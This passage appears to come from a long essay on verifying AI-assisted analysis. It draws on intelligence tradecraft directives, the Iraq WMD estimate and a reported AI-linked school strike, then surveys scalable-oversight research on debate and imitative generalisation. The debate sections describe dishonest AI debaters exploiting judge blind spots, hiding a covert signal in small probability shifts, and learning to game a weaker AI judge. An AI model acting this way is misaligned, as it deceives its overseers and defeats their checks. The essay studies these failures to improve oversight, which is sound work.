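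> Velmora will probably ban rice exports before the end of March. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because it rests mainly on one trade official, who says the minister has drafted a ban. The official heard about the draft from a superior and hasn't seen it. The official also wants the minister's job, but gave accurate reports on licences last year. Port records show no new rice licences since 3 February, although the ministry still licenses wheat exports. A computer fault might also explain the missing rice licences, but it would probably have stopped the wheat licences too. We assume the government wants to hold down food prices before the May election. If it doesn't, a ban is unlikely. We would also think a ban less likely if the ministry issued new rice licences.

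Directive 203 defines words for seven ranges of probability. For example, "unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent, "roughly even chance" 45 to 55, "likely" or "probably" 55 to 80, and "very likely" 80 to 95. Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the basis for a judgment is. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers easily confuse them.

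The second paragraph separates information (what the official said and what the records show) from an assumption (what the government wants) and from the judgment based on both. Under the directive, analysts should explain what would follow if an important assumption were wrong, and name signs that would change their view. The missing rice licences are such a sign in reverse, much like the reversal condition Lumbroso wants from AI systems. The computer fault is there because analysts must assess plausible alternatives.

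The note on the official is a *source descriptor*. Under Directive 206, it may cover a source's access, motives, possible bias and expertise, the age of the information, and the chance that someone is trying to deceive the agency. Analysts must also add a numbered citation wherever a judgment depends on a source. For longer products, ODNI strongly encourages a *source summary statement* that assesses all the sources together, including which ones matter most and which conflict.

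A policymaker who reads this page can see that the judgment about the ban depends largely on second-hand information from an ambitious man, but not whether the analyst passed over 30 other reports in which officials denied any plan for a ban. Directive 203 requires analysts to acknowledge significant contrary information, but the analyst decides what is significant. Directive 206 tells analysts to avoid exhaustive lists of sources and forbids them to add background references just to show how widely they searched. This keeps assessments short, but it means the policymaker gets no sample of the discarded reports like those some courts require for discarded documents.

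Other analysts are better placed than the policymaker to check the judgment. Those with the right clearance can use the citations to find the original reports, and an agency that reads them differently can dissent. The policymaker's trust is reasonable only if someone does check.

### How the doubts about Iraq disappeared

In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States invaded the following March, and inspectors found no stockpiles. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) concluded that most of the estimate's major key judgments were "overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting", and that the agencies had not adequately explained their uncertainties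 to policymakers.

Some doubts disappeared between the raw reports and the estimate. The estimate stated without qualification, as a key judgment, that Baghdad had mobile facilities for producing biological agents. The claim came largely from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. American officers could not question him directly because German intelligence controlled access to him. The committee found that the estimate didn't convey how uncertain this reporting was. Curveball later admitted that he had made the story up.

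A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the Defense Intelligence Agency had circulated almost 100 reports from a defector known as Curveball. Because the reports all came from him, they could all be false if he was lying, and an analyst who counted them would have thought the evidence was stronger than it was. Another defector seemed to support Curveball. The agency warned in May 2002 that this second defector was a fabricator, but it never withdrew his report, and the estimate then used it.

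The commission also found a problem with the satellite evidence on chemical weapons. Analysts believed that suspicious truck movements had increased, but at least some of the increase might have appeared only because the satellites had begun photographing the sites more often. An AI that searches one supplier's records more closely than the others' could make the same mistake.

The estimate also lost doubts through what the Senate committee described as a "layering" effect, in which analysts built new judgments on old ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a factory makes a certain chemical and, if it does, a 70 percent chance that the chemical is for weapons. Each step is "likely", but the chance that both are true is 49 percent. With a third step of the same kind, it falls to 34 percent, which is "unlikely" on Directive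 203's scale.

Finally, an unclassified white paper, released to the public a few days after the estimate, removed more of the caveats and dissent. The estimate began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, but the white paper stated this as fact. The estimate said that Iraq probably had 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical agents, with the caveat that "we have little specific information on Iraq's CW stockpile". The white paper gave a figure of a few hundred tons without the caveat. It also left out the Air Force's view that Iraq was not building its drones mainly to deliver chemical or biological weapons. It mentioned a disagreement over whether some aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium, but not that the dissenters included the Energy Department, which had the government's leading experts on the subject.

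Members of Congress could read the classified version, but few did. Dana Priest reported in the *Washington Post* in 2004 that, according to congressional aides, no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond its five-page summary. The full text was about 90 pages, so the reviewers had time to read much more of it than they did.

McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, traces Directive 203 back to this failure. Congress passed an intelligence reform law in 2004 that required ODNI to make someone responsible for the quality of analysis, and ODNI issued the first version of the directive in 2007. The present rules address most of the losses directly:

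| Problem in 2002 | Present rule |
|---|---|
| Readers couldn't tell that a claim depended largely on one defector | Describe each source's access and motives. Preferably, say which sources matter most |
| Judgments rested on other uncertain judgments | State important assumptions and what follows if they are wrong |
| "We judge" and other qualifications disappeared | Distinguish information from judgment, and express likelihood in standard terms |
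| The public text omitted or obscured dissent | Bring significant differences between agencies to the customers' attention |

The rules help the public less. Directive 206 requires agencies to remove information about sources before they publish an assessment, which protects the sources but hides how few there may be. A source descriptor also can't expose a liar whom nobody suspects. But with one, policymakers in 2002 would have known that American officers couldn't question Curveball, and they could have asked what would remain of the judgment without him.

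### Does more information help?

Analysts who worry that they have missed something usually want to read more. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), the CIA veteran Richards Heuer warned against expecting too much from this. His main evidence was a 1973 experiment by the psychologist Paul Slovic with eight experienced horse-race handicappers, who predict race results from the horses' records.

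Slovic showed the handicappers 88 kinds of information, such as the weight a horse would carry, and asked each man which 5, 10, 20 and 40 he would most want. They then predicted the results of 40 past races, with the horses' names removed. They predicted each race four times, once with each set of items from smallest to largest, and said how confident they were.

On average, their accuracy didn't change with more information. Two of the eight improved, three got worse and three stayed about the same. But all eight became steadily more confident. With five items, their confidence roughly matched their accuracy, but with 40 they were overconfident.

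The experiment had only eight handicappers, and each had ranked the information himself, so the later items were the ones he expected to help least. It therefore doesn't show that reading more is useless when nobody knows in advance where the decisive document is. A credit note from a sister company would change the supplier case even if the AI read it last. The experiment is more useful as a warning against being more confident in an AI's conclusion just because it reports having read two million documents instead of 2,000.

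### Tests of a method for weighing hypotheses

Heuer also developed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst looks for evidence against each explanation and tentatively prefers the one with the least. In the Velmora case, the missing rice licences fit both a planned ban and a computer fault, so they don't help the analyst choose between the two explanations. The wheat licences do help, because they are hard to explain if a fault stopped the licensing system.

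The method is meant to prevent confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Intelligence agencies taught it for decades before researchers tested it carefully, and the results are disappointing. For *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), Paul Lehner and colleagues gave 24 people evidence about an explosion on an American battleship. The method reduced confirmation bias only among those who had never worked as professional analysts.

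David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) ran a stricter test in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, comparing analysts who had just been trained in the method with analysts from the same cohort who used no particular method. Participants estimated the probability that a person belonged to each of four invented tribes, using statistics from which the researchers could calculate the correct answers. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probability estimates were slightly less accurate.

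A simple calculation helped much more. Many analysts gave probabilities that didn't add up to 100 percent. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's figures to total 100 percent and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61 percent.

These tests gave participants all the evidence and had no deceptive sources, so they leave out much of what makes intelligence work difficult. The method might still be useful as a record, because the table shows which alternatives an analyst considered and which evidence was decisive, even if drawing it up didn't make the analyst more accurate. But the table would list a false report from Curveball as evidence consistent with mobile laboratories, and it would omit any document that nobody found.

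Analysts' overall record is more encouraging. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what later happened. The analysts were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Their stated probabilities were also close to how often the events occurred, and where they erred, they were mostly too cautious. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show which of the analysts' methods made them accurate. Checks like this require precise probabilities, because nobody can score a forecast that something "might" happen. An AI that put a probability on every accusation of fraud would build up a record that its users could check.

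Checking whether an assessment follows the standards is difficult. In *Better Together*, Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues (2019) had 15 people rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using criteria from Directive 203. Agreement between individual raters was poor, even after training. Group averages were much more reliable, and the researchers recommend using at least three raters. Even reliable ratings would not show that reports with high scores are more often right.

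### Citing an AI as a source

Agencies now have to decide how to describe evidence that came through an AI. ICS 206-01, a standard ODNI signed on 2 December 2024, sets out how to cite public and commercial information. According to Federal News Network, it replaced a non-public 2017 standard and covers both generative AI and models that classify data. Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a practitioner's checklist, says analysts must document the tool's name, its performance (precision and recall, for example), where its training data came from, and the model's version and relevant settings.

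Pangea Research, which writes for open-source investigators, explains that the standard treats an AI tool as a source. Just as an analyst would describe a human informant's access and reliability, the analyst should describe what data a model learned from and how often it is wrong. The comparison works less well for a system that searches an archive, because the reader also needs to know which documents it opened and which it passed over. A system that found 90 percent of the relevant documents in tests may not find 90 percent in a particular search.

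The standard's sample descriptor for generative AI, which Mason reproduces in *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, names an invented platform and gives the full prompt, a request for a formal report on Beijing and its history with citations from *National Geographic*. Including the prompt is useful because readers can see that the analyst asked for citations from only one publisher. Without it, readers of a report that cited only *National Geographic* might think other publishers had nothing to add.

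McMahon's paper, published six months before the standard, is about what an AI tool would have to do to satisfy two of the nine standards in Directive 203. McMahon, a government intelligence analyst then on a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center, proposed an experiment but reported no results. In one example, a surveillance team follows a suspected spy. The tool should report that the suspect drove through stop lights and the wrong way down a one-way street. If it calls the driving "evasive", it should label that as an interpretation and cite a source on how people evade surveillance. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool should revise its conclusion. It should also offer a plausible alternative and explain why the evidence for it is weaker.

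These requirements would make an AI's reasoning easier to follow, but they apply only to the documents the tool presents. McMahon also proposed that Directive 203 require analysts to rely on "their own, independent judgment" when they use generative AI, but this would offer little protection if the AI selected a one-sided set of reports.

Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes intelligence personnel accountable for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, and requires that they be able to challenge and reject its recommendations. Agencies must tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. They must also keep the link between an AI's inputs and outputs traceable "to the maximum extent practicable", and audit their AI systems periodically. Where relevant,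 these systems must enable analysts to meet Directives 203 and 206.

Traceability could be the most valuable of these rules because it might let an auditor reconstruct what the AI had read. But the directive doesn't require anyone to estimate what a search missed, and the exceptions for secrecy may matter most in the most sensitive cases. The policy may also change. According to an undated notice on ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* page, its policies are under review for compliance with executive branch instructions, although the page still lists all three directives.

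Agencies are adopting AI before the review is finished. Hoodline's *CIA Taps AI Office Mates To Help Spies Sift Secrets Faster* (2026) reports that the CIA has used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April that AI would not do the analysts' thinking for them, but would help draft key judgments and compare drafts with the tradecraft standards. The Cipher Brief reports that analysts are experimenting with ways to validate and cite what AI contributes, and that how much confidence to place in those contributions is still an open question. In DiMolfetta (2026), *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, director John Ratcliffe argues that no risk-free approach exists and that the agency can't wait for one.

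Ellis's two tasks carry different risks. An AI that compares drafts with the standards could flag an assessment that gives no confidence level or a summary that has dropped a qualification. Such software might have detected the changes between the Iraq estimate and the white paper, since both texts were available. Drafting key judgments is riskier because the AI then selects what the busiest readers will see. The experiments on over-reliance suggest that an analyst who starts from a fluent draft won't always notice when it is wrong.

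### The strike on the school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 showed how much can depend on such decisions. Maven, a military system built by the software company Palantir, uses AI to help identify targets. *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

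The cause is disputed. Press accounts citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outlook India*'s *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude played in this strike.

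At a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, commanders could not personally have examined the evidence for each target and had to rely on what the system and their staff showed them. Each approval may still have taken longer than 86 seconds, since many people can work at once and planners may have reviewed targets weeks earlier.

The explanations in the press could all be true, but they call for different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, the software could have worked as designed and still presented a school as a military target by accurately summarizing an old record. Under Directive 206, a source descriptor may cover the age of information and whether it is still current. A date beside each target would be a simple equivalent, but it would help only if someone had the time and authority to stop a strike when the date was too old. If officers ignored warnings,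 better citations would have made little difference. If they relied too heavily on AI, they needed more time or a check that didn't depend on the same data.

To decide between these explanations, investigators would need to know what the system displayed, how old the underlying records were, and who received the warnings and when. Knowing that a person approved the strike wouldn't be enough, because that person may have seen only a name and a location on a list.

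## Can a second AI make the evidence checkable?

The purchasing director can't read the supplier archive, but a second AI can read it and object to the first one's claims. In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than the people in charge of them. Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer. The fraud memo is close to a consultancy because one AI chose all the evidence. A single advocate can usually find twelve true documents that suggest fraud, whether or not the supplier is guilty. An opponent would have a reason to look for the credit notes, as the supplier's lawyers would in a lawsuit.

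### One false step among two million

Suppose the manufacturer wants to know how many invoices in the archive charge twice for the same delivery. The first AI goes through the two million documents in order and writes down a running total after each one. It ends at 300. The second AI reads the same documents and counts only 150. It then has to name one step in the first AI's count that is false, and it names document 1,204,551:

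| Document | First AI's label | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,204,550 | charges twice | 188 |
| 1,204,551 | charges twice | 189 |
| 1,204,552 | does not | 189 |

The judge opens that document and finds an invoice for two deliveries with neighbouring numbers. The total should have stayed at 188, so the first AI loses. If the invoice had charged twice for one delivery, the first AI would have won. Either way, the judge reads one document and the two totals beside it, which takes a minute or two instead of 40,000 hours.

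The procedure works because the count starts at zero, so the final total can be wrong only if at least one step is wrong. A dishonest AI that wants to add 150 invoices can spread them over the whole archive or add them all at once, but either way the opponent needs to find only one of them.

Naming a step also takes very little information. One bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, can halve a list of candidates. Since 2²¹ is 2,097,152, 21 bits are enough to pick out any one of the two million documents.

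### How much a judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove a general result of this kind. They define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the input and what the debaters write, in a debate that an honest debater can always win. They consider questions that can be answered by a circuit, a network of simple gates that each compute one bit from two others. For example, an AND gate gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the circuit has *s* gates, the debate query complexity is at most log₂(*s*) + 3.

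The proof uses a procedure called cross-examination. Suppose the first debater says the answer is 0, and the second says it is 1. The first debater writes down the value of every gate. The second names one gate whose value it claims doesn't follow from the gate's two inputs. The judge reads the name, which takes log₂(*s*) bits, and then the values of the gate and its two inputs, which take three more. If the gate's value is wrong for those inputs, the second debater wins. Otherwise, the first does.

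If the answer really is 0, the first debater can write down the true values, and the second has no error to name. If the answer is 1, the first debater can't reach a 0 at the final gate without getting at least one gate wrong, and the second can name that gate. If the first debater instead writes a 1 at the final gate, it contradicts its own answer, and the second wins by pointing to that gate.

A circuit that adds up yes-or-no labels for two million documents might need 100 gates per document, or 200 million in all. The judge would read 28 bits to learn which gate is in dispute and three more to check it. Doubling the number of documents would add one bit. These figures don't include the invoice itself, which the judge has to read if the dispute is about whether it charges twice.

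The paper also states that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. This claim is too strong. Twenty is the base-2 logarithm of a million, and it is close to the minimum when the answer depends on every bit, because the verdict of a judge who reads only a few bits can depend on only a limited number of places in the input. The upper bound grows with the size of the circuit, though it is still only 43 bits for a circuit of a trillion gates. More generally, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length for all problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory (the class PSPACE/poly).

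The judge does little work because the debaters do nearly all of it. In the supplier case, the first AI has to write out two million totals, and the opponent has to check them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it is an open question whether debates between real language models behave as the theory predicts.

### An exact question and a good opponent

The theorem requires a question with an exact definition, and "Is this supplier dishonest?" doesn't have one. A count can show how many invoices contain a double charge. But the first AI could honestly win a debate about that number even if the supplier had refunded every double charge, because the refunds don't make any step in the count false. The manufacturer would have to ask how many double charges the supplier never repaid, and the judge would then have to trace the payments for each disputed charge, which takes several documents instead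 of one.

Loose wording also lets a debater change its claim halfway through. In tests with human debaters and judges, Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*, 2020) found that a dishonest debater could say something ambiguous early on and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. If the debaters are AIs, the system can save a copy of the debater each time it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the debate was later disputed, so it can't tailor its answer to the dispute.

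The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. A count needs much less, because an opponent that reads every document correctly will find the false steps. But if the opponent is another copy of the first AI, it may misread the same invoices, and the director would then take its lack of objections as confirmation. Using a different company's model would help. The manufacturer could also plant false steps in a practice count and see how many the opponent catches.

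### Mistakes that the judge always makes

Finally, the judge has to be right about the one step that decides the debate. Suppose she misreads one document in 10,000, always of the same kind, such as invoices that list a deposit and a final payment on separate lines. She would misread about 200 documents in the archive, and a dishonest opponent that knew her weakness could name one of them every time. Her 99.99 percent accuracy on random documents is therefore poor evidence of how often she would reach the right verdict in a debate.

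*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) discusses theoretical work by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata showing that systematic errors of this kind could let dishonest debaters win. The paper also reports that when other researchers trained AI debaters with a weaker AI as judge, accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

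A jury of AI judges might help if its members make different mistakes. In one experiment by Carro and colleagues, panels of seven AI judges read a debate and then discussed it. During the discussion, the accuracy of panels made up only of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 51 to 48 percent, which may be chance, while the accuracy of mixed-model panels rose from 58 to 64 percent. In the single-model panels, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. The judges in the mixed panels were also told to impersonate different people, so the experiment can't show that mixing models made the difference.

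### Flaws that neither side can find

A debater can know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step in the argument is wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of obfuscated arguments, and illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that it has none, arguing that it has no prime factor below a certain number X and none above it. The opponent knows that one of these statements is false, but would have to do much of the work of factoring the number to say which.

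Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. The physics debates they ran were more worrying. They believe that for every physics question they studied, a dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal mistake that was hard to find and didn't look suspicious. Honest arguments were long too. Two had more than 20 steps even with much of the argument missing, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure about a step to side with the honest debater.

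The judge then hears the same exchange whether the argument is sound or not. One debater says every step is very probably right, and the other says there must be a mistake somewhere. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 100 of them at random has only a 10 percent chance of finding it.

The running count mostly avoids this problem because each step concerns a single document that the opponent can read. An argument that the supplier intended to cheat is more likely to have it, because the argument might depend on hundreds of small, individually plausible inferences about who knew what and when. An opponent that was sure the supplier was innocent might not be able to identify the wrong inference.

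*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution in which the opponent no longer has to find the mistake. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. The prover must then choose one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If a dishonest prover has hidden a mistake so well that even the prover can't find it, the prover also can't show where the estimator's probabilities are wrong, so the estimator wins.

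An honest prover can still lose with a true argument. Suppose a conclusion requires 100 claims to be true, and the estimator gives each a probability of 99 percent. If the claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is only 37 percent. The protocol therefore guarantees an honest prover success only if the prover can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in these probabilities. It rejects unstable arguments, whether they are true or false. For an accusation of fraud, rejecting a true argument is probably better than accepting a false one.

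The protection against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, so it could still fail for a particular supplier. The theory is also new, and the first version of its main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three of the researchers later found and corrected the error. The revised paper is dated July 2026.

### Drawing claims at random

One weakness of the debate over the running count is that it punishes honest mistakes. An AI that labels 99.9 percent of documents correctly will mislabel about 2,000 out of two million. A good opponent could always name one of these, and the first AI would lose even if the supplier had cheated hundreds of times. In practice, the question needs to allow for some errors.

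*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows how a claim becomes easier to check when it would take many errors in the evidence to make it false. Suppose a claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it, and an AI says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, the AI must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting it, which is at least a quarter of the papers it counted. An opponent who checks one of the counted papers at random therefore has at least a one in four chance of finding an error. But if the AI says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one wrongly counted paper is enough to reverse the result, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it.

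In Li and colleagues' protocol, the opponent first calculates how sensitive the argument is to errors. If it is too sensitive, the AI that made it loses at once. Otherwise the opponent draws one of the smaller claims at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches something a person can judge. If an argument offers at least a one in four chance of exposure at each of three levels, one run has at least a one in 64 chance of reaching a false statement that a person can recognise. About 190 runs would raise that to 95 percent. This protection holds for every individual question, unlike the one in prover-estimator debate. The researchers also prove that no protocol can do much better with the same kind of argument if it can only ask people questions and can't use knowledge of how they reach their answers.

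In the supplier case, suppose the manufacturer suspends suppliers that have made at least 200 unrefunded double charges, and the AI lists 300. If the true number is below 200, at least 101 of the 300 are false, and ten random draws from the list would have at least a 98 percent chance of including a false one. If the AI lists only 201, as few as two could be false, and ten draws would have only about a 10 percent chance of finding one. The judge should also count how many of the ten are false, because even a good list may contain a few honest mistakes.

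The director needs a second AI mainly when the first one says that something isn't there, since she could draw ten charges from a list herself. Suppose the first AI reports that it found no credit notes from the supplier and that the archive contains fewer than five. If the archive actually contains five or more, a random sample would almost certainly miss them. Under the rules of Li and colleagues, the first AI would lose for making a claim that is too sensitive. In an ordinary debate, an opponent that has found five credit notes can show them to the director, who can read them in a few minutes.

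That makes debate most useful where random samples are weakest. But the opponent's failure to object doesn't prove that the first AI is right. If the opponent also searches only under the supplier's own name and misses the sister company, the director is no better informed than before.

### A true verdict with a second message

A debater may also use an honest victory for another purpose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater proves that it is, which is true. But many pieces of evidence would prove this, and the debater chooses the ones that also suggest the owner neglected maintenance. Nobody asked the judge about maintenance, and the opponent has no false statement to attack.

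Holland and colleagues study this in a mathematical model of debate with cross-examination, where a debater reports a long series of probabilities. The debater shifts each report slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact. Shifts below a certain size hardly affect who wins, because they are hard to distinguish from ordinary estimation errors, but over many rounds they can add up to a clear signal. The model measures how much information the transcript carries about the hidden fact. It doesn't test whether a person would notice that information or be misled by it.

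As a partial remedy, they let the opponent challenge the average of the most recent reports as well as any single one. Averaging 100 reports makes it possible to detect a constant shift about a tenth as large as the smallest one detectable in a single report. Averaging wouldn't catch shifts that cancel out, and it gives the judge more work.

In the supplier case, the first AI could defend a correct count of double charges by quoting only invoices the owner had signed. The director might then conclude that the owner was personally dishonest and cancel other contracts. To prevent this, the manufacturer could have the AI defend a randomly chosen set of invoices, and could treat anything the director learned beyond the count as unchecked.

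### Experiments with a hidden text

Researchers have tested debate by letting the debaters read a story that the judge can't see. The judge reads only their arguments and the passages they quote. A program checks each quotation against the story, so neither side can invent one. The judge is in much the same position as the director, with the story in place of the archive.

In the first of these studies, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about long texts. A year later, Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that debates between stronger AI models helped weaker judges in the same setting, and that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Persuasiveness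 apparently helped the debater defending the truth more than it helped the opponent.

Debate has done less well when the judge has the same information as the debaters. Carro and colleagues cite 2024 work by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, in which AI judges in this position did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering directly. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked whether debate helps a weaker AI judge recognise correct answers to questions that researchers can verify. According to Carro and colleagues, it helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. These results suggest that debate works mainly by giving the judge information, which the director lacks.

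### What 507 people did

Carro and colleagues ran the largest recent experiment with human judges, recruiting 507 people for five conditions. Each person saw a true and a false statement about one of ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). They chose the statement they thought was true and said how confident they were. People in the main debate condition then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again.

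Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with debate, a statistically significant change. In the consultancy condition, people questioned a single AI that defended one of the statements. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, but they became more confident.

The main result is less secure than it looks. The percentages imply that 38 of 92 people were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. They began below the 50 percent expected from guessing, partly because the researchers had balanced the groups so that about half of the participants held a false belief about the topic. Some of the rise could therefore be a return towards 50 percent. Someone answering by coin toss would get at least 53 of the 92 right about 9 percent of the time. The final difference of about nine points between the debate and consultancy groups could also be due to chance.

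Results from two other groups make the finding more convincing. These groups read the same kind of debate, then discussed it with other people or with AI models. After reading the debate but before discussing it, accuracy had risen from 52 to 63 percent in one group and from 50 to 54 percent in the other. Neither rise was statistically significant on its own. Across all three groups, though, about 48 percent of people were right before the debate and 59 percent after it, and a final figure that high would rarely occur by chance.

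As in the experiment with AI explanations, the comparison also depends on how often the AI is wrong. The researchers had the consultant defend the false statement in half of the sessions. If an adviser is right 95 percent of the time, a debate could make the director less accurate by giving equal time to an opponent that is usually wrong. Consultancy is a fair test of how people cope with an adviser that may be defending a falsehood, but it doesn't estimate how well they do with an ordinary AI adviser.

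AI judges had mixed results. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers gave them no instructions about what to believe beforehand.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. Most of the models already gave the right answer in most cases without a debate, so a debate could do little to improve their answers and could lead them to switch to wrong ones. A company that lets a cheaper AI judge the debates to save the director's time runs the same risk.

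In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the judges lacked expertise, and the debaters had better general knowledge but no private documents. The experiment is therefore good evidence about whether people can correct a mistaken belief after hearing both sides, but the earlier experiments with hidden texts are closer to the problem of an unread archive. Even those texts were short enough for the debaters to know completely. In an archive of two million documents, the decisive one may be missing from both sides' arguments.

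The two AI systems can also work together instead of as opponents. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a procedure in which they reduce a complicated disagreement to a simple point that the judge can check. Judges' accuracy rose by 12.9 percent on average, and by as much as 27.5 percent in some conditions. In the supplier case, two advisers might agree on everything except whether a payment from the sister company was a refund, and the director could settle that with a phone call. Like debate, the procedure depends on the two systems initially disagreeing.

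### A statement that people can read and apply

Debate tests conclusions that an AI has already reached. Paul Christiano suggested a different approach in 2020, which he called learning the prior. People would ask an AI for a readable statement of what it has learned from the evidence, then draw the conclusions themselves. Barnes explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021).

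Her example is a system that learns to recognise dog breeds from labelled photographs in which every husky is standing on snow. A system that only tries to fit the labels may learn that a white background means a husky, and will then fail with a husky on grass. The description "a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" fits the photographs equally well, and people find it a far more plausible account of what a husky is. The method uses their judgment to choose between the two.

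Let *z* be a statement, *x* the facts of a case and *y* its known outcome. The method searches for the *z* that gives the highest value of

log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*).

The first term is how plausible people find the statement before they see the data. The second adds up how probable they would consider the actual outcome of each known case if the statement were true. People supply both judgments, but they can't assess millions of candidate statements, so the method trains a model to imitate their judgments and uses it in the search.

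Suppose auditors have already investigated 20 double charges and decided which were fraud and which were mistakes. Suppose also that people who accept a rule give a probability of 90 percent to the outcome it predicts. Three candidate statements might score as follows, using natural logarithms:

| Statement *z* | P(*z*) | Outcomes predicted correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is fraud if the supplier kept the money after a complaint | 0.1 | 19 of 20 | −6.6 |
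| It is fraud if the supplier's name resembles that of a famous fraudster | 0.0001 | 20 of 20 | −11.3 |
| Half of all double charges are fraud, and nothing helps to tell which | 0.5 | none | −14.6 |

The first statement's score is log 0.1 for its plausibility, plus 19 times log 0.9 for the cases it gets right, plus log 0.1 for the one it gets wrong. The rule about names fits the data better but scores lower because people find it so implausible. Evidence can still outweigh their doubts. If the first statement were wrong in four of the 20 cases, the rule about names would score higher.

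The director would then read the winning statement and apply it by checking whether the new supplier had kept the money after a complaint. The AI can't supply its reasons afterwards, because the conclusion comes from people applying the statement. If an AI had relied on a supplier's name, that rule would have to appear in *z*, where people could see and reject it.

But a short statement may leave out most of what an AI has learned. A rule about complaints doesn't cover suppliers that refund through a sister company, currencies that change between invoice and payment, or customers that agreed to pay in instalments. Adding each exception improves the fit but makes *z* longer. If the best statement needed one 15-word sentence for every hundred documents, it would run to 300,000 words, or about 1,000 pages. Barnes also doubts whether words can efficiently express everything a model learns. For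 example, a full description of what an image model has learned about pictures would be extremely long.

A long statement is also hard to judge for plausibility. Small doubts about its separate claims would add up, and nobody could keep track of the total doubt because the claims would depend on one another.

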